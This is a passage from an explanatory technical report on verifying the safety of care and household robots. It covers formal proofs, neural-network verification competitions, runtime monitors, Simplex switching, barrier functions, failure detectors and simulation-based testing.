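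Distances like these are hard to find in a home. With an obstacle 1.25 m away, the example robot may travel at up to 1.48 m/s if nothing else moves, but only 0.77 m/s if people may walk at 1 m/s. In a doorway with 0.25 m of clearance, the same change lowers the limit from 0.61 to 0.12 m/s, at which the robot takes more than eight seconds to cover a metre. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved some liveness properties, for example that the robot can cross an intersection if whatever is crossing its path keeps moving and doesn't block the way forever.

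### How often researchers use each method

Model checking is by far the most common method in the literature. Of the 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that Azaiez and colleagues surveyed, 130 used model checking, 24 used runtime verification (checking a robot while it works) and 18 used theorem proving. These categories overlap. Thirty-one papers, or 17%, combined different formal methods, up from 13% in the 2019 survey by Luckcuck and colleagues.

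These are counts of publications, not deployed robots. One robot can be the subject of several papers, as the Care-O-bot was, and a company that verifies its products may never publish anything. The counts are good evidence of what researchers find workable, but they are almost no help in estimating how many robots in use have been verified by proof.

### Can anyone prove anything about a physical machine?

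The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that proofs apply to abstract things, such as algorithms, and never to physical ones. A running program is a physical process, so whether it behaves as expected is an empirical question, and no proof can guarantee the answer. Fetzer was writing about ordinary computer programs, but his objection applies even more strongly to a robot, whose behavior also depends on its wheels, its brakes and the floor it drives on.

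Suppose the robot keeps its 0.60 m from a wall, but the kitchen floor is wet and the brakes deliver only half the expected force. It then needs 1.15 m to stop, and in the worst case it hits the wall at about 0.74 m/s, nearly three quarters of its original speed. The theorem is still true, because it applies only when the braking is at least *b*.

Fetzer's point is correct, and people who do this work largely accept it. Mitsch and colleagues write that "any model we can possibly build necessarily deviates from the real system". They and others have three replies, which reduce the gap between the model and the real system but don't eliminate it.

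A proof makes its assumptions explicit, so engineers can check them. "Is the robot safe?" is too vague to test, but they can measure how hard the robot brakes on a wet floor (*b*) and how long its program takes to react. If a measurement is uncertain, they can use a pessimistic value for *b*, or add the largest possible position error to the safe distance. This is a considerable gain over testing alone, because a few measurements then support a conclusion about infinitely many situations. It works less well for assumptions that nobody wrote down. For example, the proof assumes that the sensors detect the obstacle, but a laser scanner may not detect a glass door.

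Engineers can also make the code match the model more closely. Mitsch and colleagues describe how another team used a theorem prover to show that a program in the C programming language correctly implements its specification for avoiding obstacles. That team argued only informally about the robot's motion, so its proof complements the one by Mitsch and colleagues. A more direct method is to generate the code from the verified model. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) cites VeriPhy, a tool that produces executable controllers this way. Generating the code removes many opportunities for human error, but the processor can still fail and the brakes can still wear out.

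The remaining option is to check the assumptions while the robot is working. A runtime monitor can compare successive sensor readings and test whether the change between them is possible under the verified model. If it is not, the monitor triggers a safe response, usually a stop. This catches many mismatches that nobody foresaw. On the wet kitchen floor, however, the monitor can detect the weak braking only once the robot has begun to brake, and its emergency response relies on the same brakes.

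## What can be proved about a robot run by a neural network?

Engineers can prove useful properties of small neural networks. For networks with millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the properties they can prove are mostly narrower, such as that a tiny change to one image doesn't alter the network's answer. The newest robots often run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Many of these models have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the latest competition between verification tools.

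### Missing rules and missing definitions

The Care-O-bot proofs started from human-readable rules. A trained network contains no such rules, so an engineer has nothing to translate into a model checker's language. Farrell and colleagues describe a trade-off in which explicit rules are often easier to verify, but learned components usually scale better. Of the 181 papers that Azaiez and colleagues surveyed, only 31 applied formal methods to a learned component.

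The property to be proved is also hard to specify. Proving that "the robot detects every person on the floor" requires a definition of which images show a person, and nobody has one that a program could apply to pixels. Such a definition would largely remove the need for the network.

Researchers therefore prove a narrower property called local robustness. They take one photograph that a person has labelled and check whether the network still gives the right label when every pixel changes by a small amount. A proof covers an enormous number of images, but they are all nearly identical, so it does not cover a photograph of the same user in a different dressing gown.

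*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of problems from indoor robotics called MetaRoom. The task is to determine whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera moves much further than that whenever its wheels turn.

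Another option is to train a second network to generate the images. One competition problem concerns a controller that uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings, and produces an image for the controller. Together, the generator and controller form a network with four inputs, so a tool can check ranges of positions. The proof is relevant to the real aircraft only to the extent that the generated images are realistic.

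### Bounds on a small network

Most of these questions have the same form, described in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). The engineer chooses a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and the verifier tries to show that none of those inputs produces any of the unsafe outputs.

Suppose a network sets a care robot's speed from *x*, the distance in metres between a person and the centre of the robot's path. Positive values mean the person is on the right, and negative values mean the left. Two units in the middle of the network compute

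a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x),

and a third adds them to give the speed, a + b, in metres per second. Units that replace negative numbers with zero, known as ReLUs, are very common in real networks. The person may be anywhere from 1 m on the left to 1 m on the right, and the speed must never exceed 1.2 m/s.

The simplest method starts with the input's interval and computes an interval for each later value in the network. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1. The computed interval for the speed is therefore 0 to 2 m/s, and the proof fails.

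The network is in fact safe, because its speed never exceeds 1 m/s. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats *a* and *b* as independent. It allows both to be 1 at once, even though *a* reaches 1 only when the person is on the far right and *b* only when the person is on the far left. In a network with many layers, this looseness usually grows from one layer to the next.

Splitting the problem into two cases fixes it. The speed is at most 1 in both, because *b* is 0 when the person is on the right and *a* is 0 when the person is on the left. The cases cover every position, so they prove the property.

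Bounds that depend on *x* make the split unnecessary here. For *x* between −1 and 1, *a* is at most (1 + *x*)/2 and *b* is at most (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, *x* cancels, so the speed is at most 1. The most successful tools compute linear bounds like these on graphics processors and, where the bounds are still too loose, split the problem into cases.

### Why exact answers can take so long

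Each ReLU either passes its input on or replaces it with zero, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these two states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Within one combination the network does only linear arithmetic, which a computer can check quickly, but there can be too many combinations to check one by one.

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the exact problem is NP-complete. If somebody proposes an unsafe input, anyone can check it by running the network, but no known method finds such inputs quickly for every network. Their proof shows that networks can encode logic puzzles. Take the condition "p or q or r", writing 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

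1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r)

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 if none is. A network can contain one such unit for every condition in a puzzle, with further units to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. An input that satisfies every condition solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore be fast on all such puzzles, and after decades of trying nobody has found a method that is.

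This result concerns the worst case, and problems in practice are often easier. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 networks that encode puzzles of this kind, and four tools solved all of them. It also included 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 ReLUs. When researchers first checked these networks, some checks took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes each.

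### Following the robot over time

A robot's movements change what it senses next, so checking single decisions is not enough. Closed-loop verification analyzes the network and the robot's physics together. It starts from a set of possible positions, bounds the commands the network could give there, computes where those commands could take the robot, and repeats from those new positions.

Errors in the calculated range of positions build up from step to step. Suppose a robot is 1.0 to 1.2 m from a kitchen counter, and at each step its network commands it to move half the remaining distance. The first command is between 0.5 and 0.6 m, so the robot ends up 0.5 to 0.6 m from the counter. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range of 0.4 to 0.7 m, because it subtracts the longest command from the shortest distance (1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4) and the shortest command from the longest distance (1.2 − 0.5 =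 0.7).

| Step | True distance (m) | Interval bounds (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.15 | −0.2 to 0.475 |

By the third step, the bounds include a collision that cannot happen. The robot gives its longest command only when it is furthest away, but the calculation no longer takes this into account.

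Many tools preserve the link between quantities by using zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding between −1 and 1 times each of several directions. In the example, the distance is 1.1 + 0.1*e* and the command is 0.55 + 0.05*e*, where *e* is the same unknown number in both. Subtracting the command from the distance gives exactly 0.55 + 0.05*e*. Real networks and physics are nonlinear in ways that a zonotope can only enclose approximately, so each step still adds some error.

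As in the proof about braking, an invariant removes the need to follow the robot step by step. In one of the competition's problem sets, a second network marks out a set of safe states, and the tool must either prove that the robot can never leave that set or find a counterexample. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the robots have two to six state variables, such as position and speed. Three tools solved all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

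In another set of problems, the tools must determine whether a controller will steadily bring a small drone back to balance. These networks have only 275 parameters, but only two tools solved all 80 problems, and no other tool solved more than nine. The problems replace the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, which keeps the arithmetic simple but means that a proof applies only to an approximation of a model of a drone.

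The annual competition ARCH-COMP has a category for neural networks that control physical systems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools and 12 problems. The 2026 competition had four tools and 12 problems, compared with 13 tools and 30 problem sets at VNN-COMP. This means that far fewer groups are testing each other's work on closed loops.

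### What the tools can handle now

VNN-COMP's main track had 3,373 problems in 2026, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%). A problem counts as solved if the tool either proves that the network has the required property or finds a counterexample, and 1,182 of the answers were counterexamples. On traffic-sign recognition, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples in 45 problems but no proofs. Nearly a third of all the problems involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and without those α,β-CROWN solved 91%.

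Results for individual problem sets are more informative:

| Problem set | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Drone balance | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 466,000–7.4 million | 99 of 100 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
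| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Difficulty depends on more than a network's size. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its problems change only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are hard to verify even when they are tiny, because they contain more kinds of curved functions. The transformers in these problems were deliberately made shallow and narrow, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The easiest problems were also removed, so 123 of 200 probably understates what the tool could do on a random selection.

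Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. Ladner and colleagues note that this set contains few problems with known counterexamples, so it may not reveal false proofs. Ten of ACT's answers on other sets were also marked wrong or unsupported, so the lower figure is safer to rely on.

OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as VGG-16 and 100,000 times as many as the competition's vision transformers. The comparison with the transformers matters more because OpenVLA consists largely of transformers.

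Work on language models gives some idea of how much remains to be done. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for checking whether the next word from GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, stays the same when the numbers that represent its input change slightly. The method multiplies approximate bounds by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, a search for counterexamples found no false verdicts in 150 GPT-2 checks, but at one size of change the method verified only 40% of cases, compared with 54% at a factor of 1.5. Because the factor was chosen through testing, the verdicts are good test evidence but not proof.

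Verification is harder still when the robot takes instructions in words, because there are so many possible instructions. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ instructions of ten fragments each. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that can only try inputs and observe outputs may have to try them all, so practical verification has to be limited to a set of inputs that can be described compactly. For a care robot, the set might be every sentence of the form "bring me the" followed by an ingredient. A proof for that set would not cover a user's remark such as "I can't find the pasta".

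Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One of the competition's image classifiers labels 83.5% of standard test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% stay correct when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. A classifier of the same design, trained for changes of 8/255, labels only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%, and both figures are too low for a robot working in a kitchen.

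The verifiers can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers marked as wrong or unsupported. Vibecheck came second with none, although two researchers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to output a proof that separate software can check. Rounding is a subtler problem. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but the robot's processor rounds them, so an output very close to the limit can fall on either side.

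### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework for giving AI systems in general a quantitative safety guarantee. In this framework, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model. Mitsch and colleagues' proof about stopping distances already fits this framework. Its world model is the robot's equations of motion plus a top speed for people, its specification forbids collisions while the robot is moving, and its verifier is a theorem prover.

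It is much harder to see how to build a world model for a robot that does household chores. The model would have to cover a pan boiling over, a rug slipping and a confused user grabbing the robot's arm, and the specification would have to define harm. Farrell and colleagues count modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the main difficulties in verifying autonomous systems. A world model trained on data could cover more situations, but *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) warns against inferring safety from accurate predictions alone, because errors in sensing, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. Fetzer's objection also applies, because a guarantee proved for the model may not hold for the robot in a real house.

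Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this in their definition. The world model need only include the effects that matter to the specification, though where feasible it should allow for more than can really happen. It can also be a set of models, or a probability distribution over them, if nobody knows which one is right.

This reply works well for narrow specifications. To prove that a robot never hits anyone while moving, an engineer only has to assume a top speed for people, not a theory of how they behave. The reply is much weaker for broad specifications. If the robot must never cause an injury, almost everything in the kitchen matters, and a cautious model has to include the possibility that any packet contains an allergen and any pan might tip over. The verifier would then reject nearly every action, and might well reject doing nothing too, because a user who has fallen needs help.

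*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that robots and other agents learn world models that software can analyse formally. It cites early work in which researchers could measure the error of such a model. An engineer could then widen the safety margins to match the error, as they would for an uncertain braking force. But the measurement would hold only in surroundings like those where it was taken.

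## What is checked while the robot is working?

Engineers can check a robot during operation even when they could prove little about it beforehand. A runtime monitor is a program that reads events from the working robot and reports whether they satisfy a stated property. It checks only the current run, so it doesn't need a model of everything the robot might do, and the size of the robot's neural network doesn't matter. Azaiez and colleagues found that the number of papers published each year on runtime verification of robots has risen substantially since 2013.

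### How a monitor reaches a verdict

A monitor gives one of three verdicts at any moment: satisfied, violated or undecided. For example, a rule may require the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of the smoke alarm starting. To check this rule, the monitor needs only a clock and a record of any deadline still running.

| Time | Event | Deadline running | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
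| 12:00:00 | robot starts fetching pasta | none | undecided |
| 12:03:10 | alarm starts | 12:05:10 | undecided |
| 12:04:40 | robot calls support | none | undecided |
| 12:20:00 | alarm starts again | 12:22:00 | undecided |
| 12:22:01 | none | expired | violated |
| 12:23:15 | robot calls support | none | violated |

The late call at 12:23:15 does not change the verdict. Bollig (2026) proves in *Runtime Verification* that a verdict of satisfied or violated is permanent, because the monitor gives it only when every possible continuation would lead to the same answer.

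For the same reason, the verdict was still undecided at 12:04:40, although the robot had done everything right. The rule covers the robot's whole working life, and the robot could always miss the next alarm. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues that a monitor should treat its log as the beginning of a longer behaviour. An engineer can therefore report that a robot went 400 hours without a violation, but no monitor can confirm that it will always obey the rule.

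A monitor can confirm some liveness properties, but it can never report them violated. For example, "the robot eventually delivers the pasta" is satisfied once the robot delivers it. A monitor can never decide whether "the robot keeps returning to the kitchen" holds, because any log could continue with endless visits or with no more visits. The same problem affects the alarm rule without its deadline. Bollig calls the beginning of a run "ugly" if no continuation can produce a verdict, and this applies to every beginning for the kitchen and alarm properties.

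### Monitors for the Robot Operating System

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a software platform on which a robot's components run as separate programs and exchange messages. ROSMonitoring generates monitors that intercept these messages and pass them to another program, the oracle, which checks whether they satisfy the specified property. Because the oracle is separate from the monitors, engineers can choose the language in which they specify the property. A monitor can either just log violations or filter out any message that would violate the property.

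Messages on different channels may arrive out of order, which can make a monitor's verdicts wrong. In *ROSMonitoring 2.0*, Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024) monitored the battery software of a firefighting drone. Reports of the battery's status often reached the monitor before the readings they were based on, so the monitor frequently reported violations that had not happened. Sorting the messages by the time they were sent removed all the wrong verdicts but caused long delays, because the monitor released nothing until it held at least one message from every channel.

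That method can keep the monitor from reporting a violation of the alarm rule. If the robot never calls support, the channel for calls stays empty, so the monitor would hold back the alarm message indefinitely. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues list timeouts, which would limit the wait, as future work.

Filtering a long-running task, such as a drive across the house, takes more care than blocking one message. If the monitor just drops a request, the program that sent it waits forever for an answer, and if it blocks the progress reports, the robot keeps driving. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) describes an extension that avoids both problems by returning a proper refusal to a new request and sending a cancellation for a task already under way.

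One experiment tested a runtime monitor on a simulated robot whose navigation software and arm software had no information about each other. In one scenario, the robot received a request to open its gripper while carrying a box. It dropped the box when running without the monitor, but refused the request and kept driving when the monitor was in use. Adding the monitor required no changes to the navigation or arm software.

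In a separate stress test with thousands of very short computing tasks, monitoring made the work take a median of 6.5 times as long across 7,600 settings. For a single pair of programs, it added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per task, which would hardly matter on a half-minute trip to the kitchen. However, longer exchanges of messages added more time, and the oracle in this test approved everything without evaluating a formula, so checking a real property would take longer.

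### Warning before the violation

An ordinary monitor reports a violation only after it has happened. A predictive monitor also uses a model of the robot to rule out futures that cannot occur. If, according to the model, the robot never interrupts a trip, and the current trip has at least three minutes left when the alarm starts, the monitor can immediately report that the robot will miss the two-minute deadline.

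*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) describes such a monitor for a rover that inspects a simulated nuclear waste store. The rover visits a series of waypoints and must return to the entrance and abort its mission if it measures high radiation. After a high reading, the monitor detected that the rover could no longer complete the mission, two events before the rover reported the abort. On a normal mission, the monitor confirmed eight events before the end that the rover would visit every waypoint.

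These predictions hold only while the robot's behaviour fits the model. If the rover continues its inspection after a high reading, the tool returns a fourth verdict, "rejected", which means the model no longer applies. The model does not cover burst tyres, so the tool gives no warning of them.

The monitor took 1.84 milliseconds per event on the rover. On an artificial model with 200 densely connected states, it took about 700 milliseconds per event, after more than six minutes of preparation. Ferrando and colleagues attribute this slowness to their current implementation and suggest faster replacements. But 200 states is far fewer than the 130,593 in one of the Care-O-bot models, and a warning that arrives about 700 milliseconds late is of little use for a moving arm.

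### Handing over to a simpler controller

Detecting danger is useful only if the robot can then respond safely. In the Simplex arrangement, engineers pair a complex controller they cannot verify, such as a neural network, with a simple one they can. A decision module normally runs the complex controller and switches to the simple one when safety requires it.

The module must hand over control while the simple controller can still keep the robot safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as one from which the simple controller can keep the robot safe from then on, allowing for the robot's inertia. The robot must start in a recoverable state. At each decision, the module accepts the complex controller's command only if the robot will still be in a recoverable state at the next decision. Otherwise, it switches to the simple controller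 at once. The robot is still recoverable then because the previous command passed the test.

The margin can be narrow. The robot from the stopping-distance proof, moving at 1 m/s, needs 0.5 m to stop if it brakes now and 0.6025 m if it first accelerates until the next decision. If it is 0.58 m from a wall and the complex controller wants to accelerate, the module must switch at once, while the robot can still stop in time.

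*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) lists three ways to perform the test. The module can shrink the recoverable region by the greatest distance the robot could move in one step, simulate the step, or calculate every state the robot could reach during that step. All three depend on knowing how the robot moves.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the complex controller of a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. In 4,000 simulated runs with exactly the equations used in the proof, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within 0.98 m of its path. With the same setting, the real robot strayed by up to 11.44 m.

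In a more realistic simulation, looking ten steps ahead seemed to be enough. On the real robot, ten steps still led to three violations in 129 interventions, the worst 1.11 m from the path. With fifteen steps, there were no violations in 70 interventions, and the robot stayed within 0.69 m of the path. The team arrived at fifteen steps by trial, so the case for the real robot's safety depends on test evidence as well as the proof. Looking further ahead also makes the module switch away from the preferred controller earlier, so that controller is used less.

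The arrangement worked with a learned controller, a neural network that had learned from a human driver. In three outdoor runs with a twelve-step lookahead, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path and needed about one brief intervention per run. Each decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most, within the 50 ms available.

Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee fails if the simple controller or the decision module does not run correctly, for example because all three share a computer that has crashed.

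### Limiting speed with a barrier function

A control barrier function corrects commands gradually instead of handing over control. The engineer chooses a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a minimum distance of 0.5 m from a person, with *d* as the present distance,

h = d − 0.5.

The robot may then use only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which *h* changes and γ is a gain chosen by the engineer. The safety margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets smaller, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

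If the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed *v*, the margin shrinks at rate *v*, so the condition becomes

v ≤ γ(d − 0.5).

With a gain of 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 1 m/s when it is 1.5 m away. At 1 m the limit is 0.5 m/s, and at 0.6 m it is 0.1 m/s. At 1.5 m, the filter leaves a command of 0.8 m/s from the neural network unchanged and reduces a command of 1.4 m/s to 1 m/s. A robot that always drives at the limit gets ever closer to a distance of 0.5 m without reaching it.

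A moving person uses up part of the allowance. If she walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot must be stationary by the time she is 1.5 m away, and it must back away if she comes any closer.

The gain also has to suit the brakes. With a gain of 2, the robot could approach at 2 m/s from 1.5 m away, but braking at 1 m/s² from that speed takes 2 m and the robot has only 1 m to spare. The formula would require a deceleration the robot cannot deliver. A gain of 1 requires at most 1 m/s² in this example, which is the brakes' limit.

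Jäger and colleagues, who argue for Simplex, list further drawbacks. Finding a valid function for a robot with complicated motion and limited motors is an open problem. Constraints may conflict and leave no permitted command. Near the limit, the filter can switch on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors. None of these problems arises in the one-dimensional example, but a robot in a narrow corridor with people on both sides could easily face conflicting constraints.

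### Detecting failure in learned policies

Distances are easy to express in a formula, but no one has a formula for recognizing that a robot is about to fumble a packet of pasta, so researchers train failure detectors for vision-language-action models. At each moment, the detector produces a failure score, in some designs from the policy's internal values, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

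Many recent detectors set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses the scores from successful runs. Suppose a developer records the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and uses the largest of the 19 as the threshold. If a new successful run is of the same kind, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *FailureSpot* (2026) use a version in which the threshold changes during the task, because scores rise and fall even in successful runs.

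The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, not to missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would meet it. The two papers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detector's success rates on failures and on normal behaviour. A balanced accuracy of 80% could mean that the detector catches 80% of failures with 20% false alarms, or that it catches only 60% with no false alarms, and the difference matters for a robot in a home.

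False alarms can also outnumber real ones when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails at 10 of 1,000 tasks and its detector catches 8 of those failures. A 5% false-alarm rate on the other 990 tasks adds about 50 false alarms, so roughly six alarms in seven are false, and the user may well stop paying attention to them. Raising the detector's threshold lowers the false-alarm rate, but the detector then misses more failures or reacts later. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two scores passes its threshold. This can catch more failures, but if each score has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate could be as high as 10%.

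The guarantee also requires the new runs to resemble the old ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* sets its thresholds on familiar tasks and applies them to unfamiliar ones. The guarantee no longer strictly holds for the unfamiliar tasks, although the scores of successful runs stayed similar in its experiments. To address this problem, *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates detectors for changes in what the robot sees or in how people word their instructions.

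Identifying the type of failure, which a robot must do to choose a remedy, is even harder. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested three versions of a classifier on real robots. The versions identified the right type in 54% to 57% of cases on familiar data, but in only 13% to 22% on unfamiliar data, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

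### Wrong readings, wrong rules and robots that fall

A monitor can allow unsafe behavior if its sensor data is wrong. If the person is 0.9 m away but the sensor reports 1.5 m, the barrier function calculates correctly from the reported distance and permits 1 m/s, when the limit should be 0.4 m/s. Bollig describes systems in which an error changes nothing the observer can see, so no monitor can detect it, however long it runs. Detecting such an error requires another source of information, such as a bumper that registers contact with a glass door that the laser scanner missed.

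Noise also forces a compromise when estimating how sharply a path bends. Jäger and colleagues made this estimate from nearby points on the path. When they used few points, noise triggered needless interventions, but with many, the estimate could miss a sharp bend. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts that let a monitor report when it lacks information, including one for a property that will remain undefined on the available data. Engineers would still have to decide how the robot should respond to that verdict.

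A monitor can also enforce a bad rule. A filter that enforced ALMI's draft rule on falls would block the call for an unconscious user even if the robot's software issued it. The rule in Paltrinieri and Ferrando's simulation has a similar weakness. It forbids the robot to open its gripper while driving but does not stop the robot. If the gripper had caught someone's sleeve, the monitor would keep the gripper closed while the robot went on pulling. A filter therefore needs validation as much as the software it supervises, particularly because it can override that software.

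Most of these methods end by stopping the robot, which raises a more basic problem for robots that have to balance. A wheeled robot that loses power usually stays where it is. A two-legged robot needs working motors, sensors and software to stand, so cutting the power makes it fall. The newspaper Mint reports that some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and quotes a safety engineer's warning that one could crush a person. If the centre of mass of an 80 kg robot drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 630 joules, roughly sixteen times the kinetic energy of a robot of the same mass rolling at 1 m/s.

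In Simplex terms, the simple controller for such a robot has to keep it balanced or bring it down in a controlled way, rather than just switch everything off. It has to do this using some of the same joints that may have caused the emergency. The German company Neura Robotics says that its 80 kg humanoid tries to regain its balance if, for example, a knee stops responding, and collapses onto itself if it can't. Supporting this claim would take trials in which joints fail at different points in a stride and while the robot is carrying something.

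Other makers avoid the problem by putting the battery and electronics in a heavy wheeled base, as Dexmate does, or by keeping the robots behind Plexiglas, as Agility does with its humanoids at a car-parts factory. ALMI's TIAGo also has a wheeled base, so it can stop without falling, but a stopped robot could still block the kitchen doorway during a fire. An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization expects to publish a standard on loss of stability by mid-2028.

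## How does simulation find failures, and how far can it be trusted?

Engineers can run a robot's own software in a simulated home, where a collision hurts nobody and a computer can repeat the same trip thousands of times. Simulation is good for discovering failures but less reliable for predicting how often the real robot will fail, because simulated floors, cameras and people differ from real ones. Researchers still rely on it heavily. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers on robot testing and counted 43 about simulation and 13 about real-world trials.

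### The parts of a simulation test

A scenario is everything that happens around the robot during one test. For a care robot, the smoke alarm might start 12 seconds into a trip to fetch pasta, while the user stands in the kitchen doorway. A generator is a program that produces scenarios, either at random or with some aim. An oracle determines whether the robot passed, and a coverage measure records how much of the robot's possible behaviour the tests have exercised.

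An oracle can be the same program as a runtime monitor, but it can read a person's exact position from the simulator, whereas a monitor on a real robot depends on the robot's sensors. Some rules may still be undecided when the simulation ends and the oracle has to give a verdict. Engineers can then run the simulation for longer, count the case as a failure, or leave it out.

### Testing a handover

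*Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) tests the software that the robot BERT 2 uses to hand an object to a person. The robot waits for a voice command, picks up the object, holds it out and waits for a second command. Before letting go, it checks sensor readings for the person's gaze, hand position and pull. The simulated person consists of a head and a hand.

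The team compared three test generators. The first strung together random human actions, and the second did the same but always activated the robot first. For the third, the team modelled the handover and used a model checker to find paths through the model, such as one where the robot lets go. The human's actions in each path became a test.

| Requirement | 100 random tests | 100 random tests with activation | 4 tests from the model |
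|---|---|---|---|
| Let go when all three readings are positive | never arose | never arose | arose twice, passed |
| Don't close the gripper near the person's hand | 2 failures | no failures | no failures |
| Keep the robot's hand below 250 mm/s | failed every test | failed every test | failed every test |
| If the robot hits the person, be below 250 mm/s | never arose | never arose | 1 failure |

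In 200 random tests, the robot never handed over the object. For a handover, the person has to give both commands at the right moments and then look, reach and pull, which almost never happens when their actions are random. An earlier version of the study, *Coverage-Driven Verification* (2015), measured code coverage and found that the lines that open the gripper had not run in any of the 200 random tests, so a mistake in them would have gone unnoticed.

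The random tests were still worth running, because only they revealed that the gripper could close near the person's hand. In the model, people follow the handover procedure, so the tests derived from it didn't include someone reaching in at the wrong time.

The team also listed 33 combinations of what the person does and how the robot responds, 13 of which should be impossible if the software is correct. A new set of 100 random tests reached only 7 of the other 20, and in 55 of those tests the person never activated the robot. Another 340 tests from the model reached the rest of the 20.

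Complete coverage means only that the tests reached everything on the list, and it doesn't help if the oracle is wrong. The oracle for the gripper reported a failure if the centre of the person's hand was within 5 cm of the robot's hand. An adult's fingertips are more than 5 cm from the centre of the hand, so the gripper could close on a finger and still pass the test.

### Searching for a failure

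Engineers can search for a scenario that makes the robot fail, which is called falsification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes this as an optimisation problem in which the algorithm changes the scenario to minimise a measure of safety. If the requirement is written in signal temporal logic, the natural measure is the robustness value, which is negative when the robot violates the requirement. The algorithm needs no access to the robot's program, so the method also works on large neural networks.

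Suppose a care robot drives along a corridor at 1 m/s and must stay at least 0.5 m from people. A person is standing 4 m ahead and 2 m to one side, and is about to walk straight across the robot's path. The search can vary how long she waits and how fast she walks. The robot has a fault that the testers don't know about, which is that it never slows down for anyone approaching from the side. Treating the robot and the person as points, a search might go like this:

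| Try | Wait (s) | Walking speed (m/s) | Closest distance (m) | Robustness value (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.41 | +0.91 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.71 | +0.21 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.02 | +0.52 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.31 | −0.19 |

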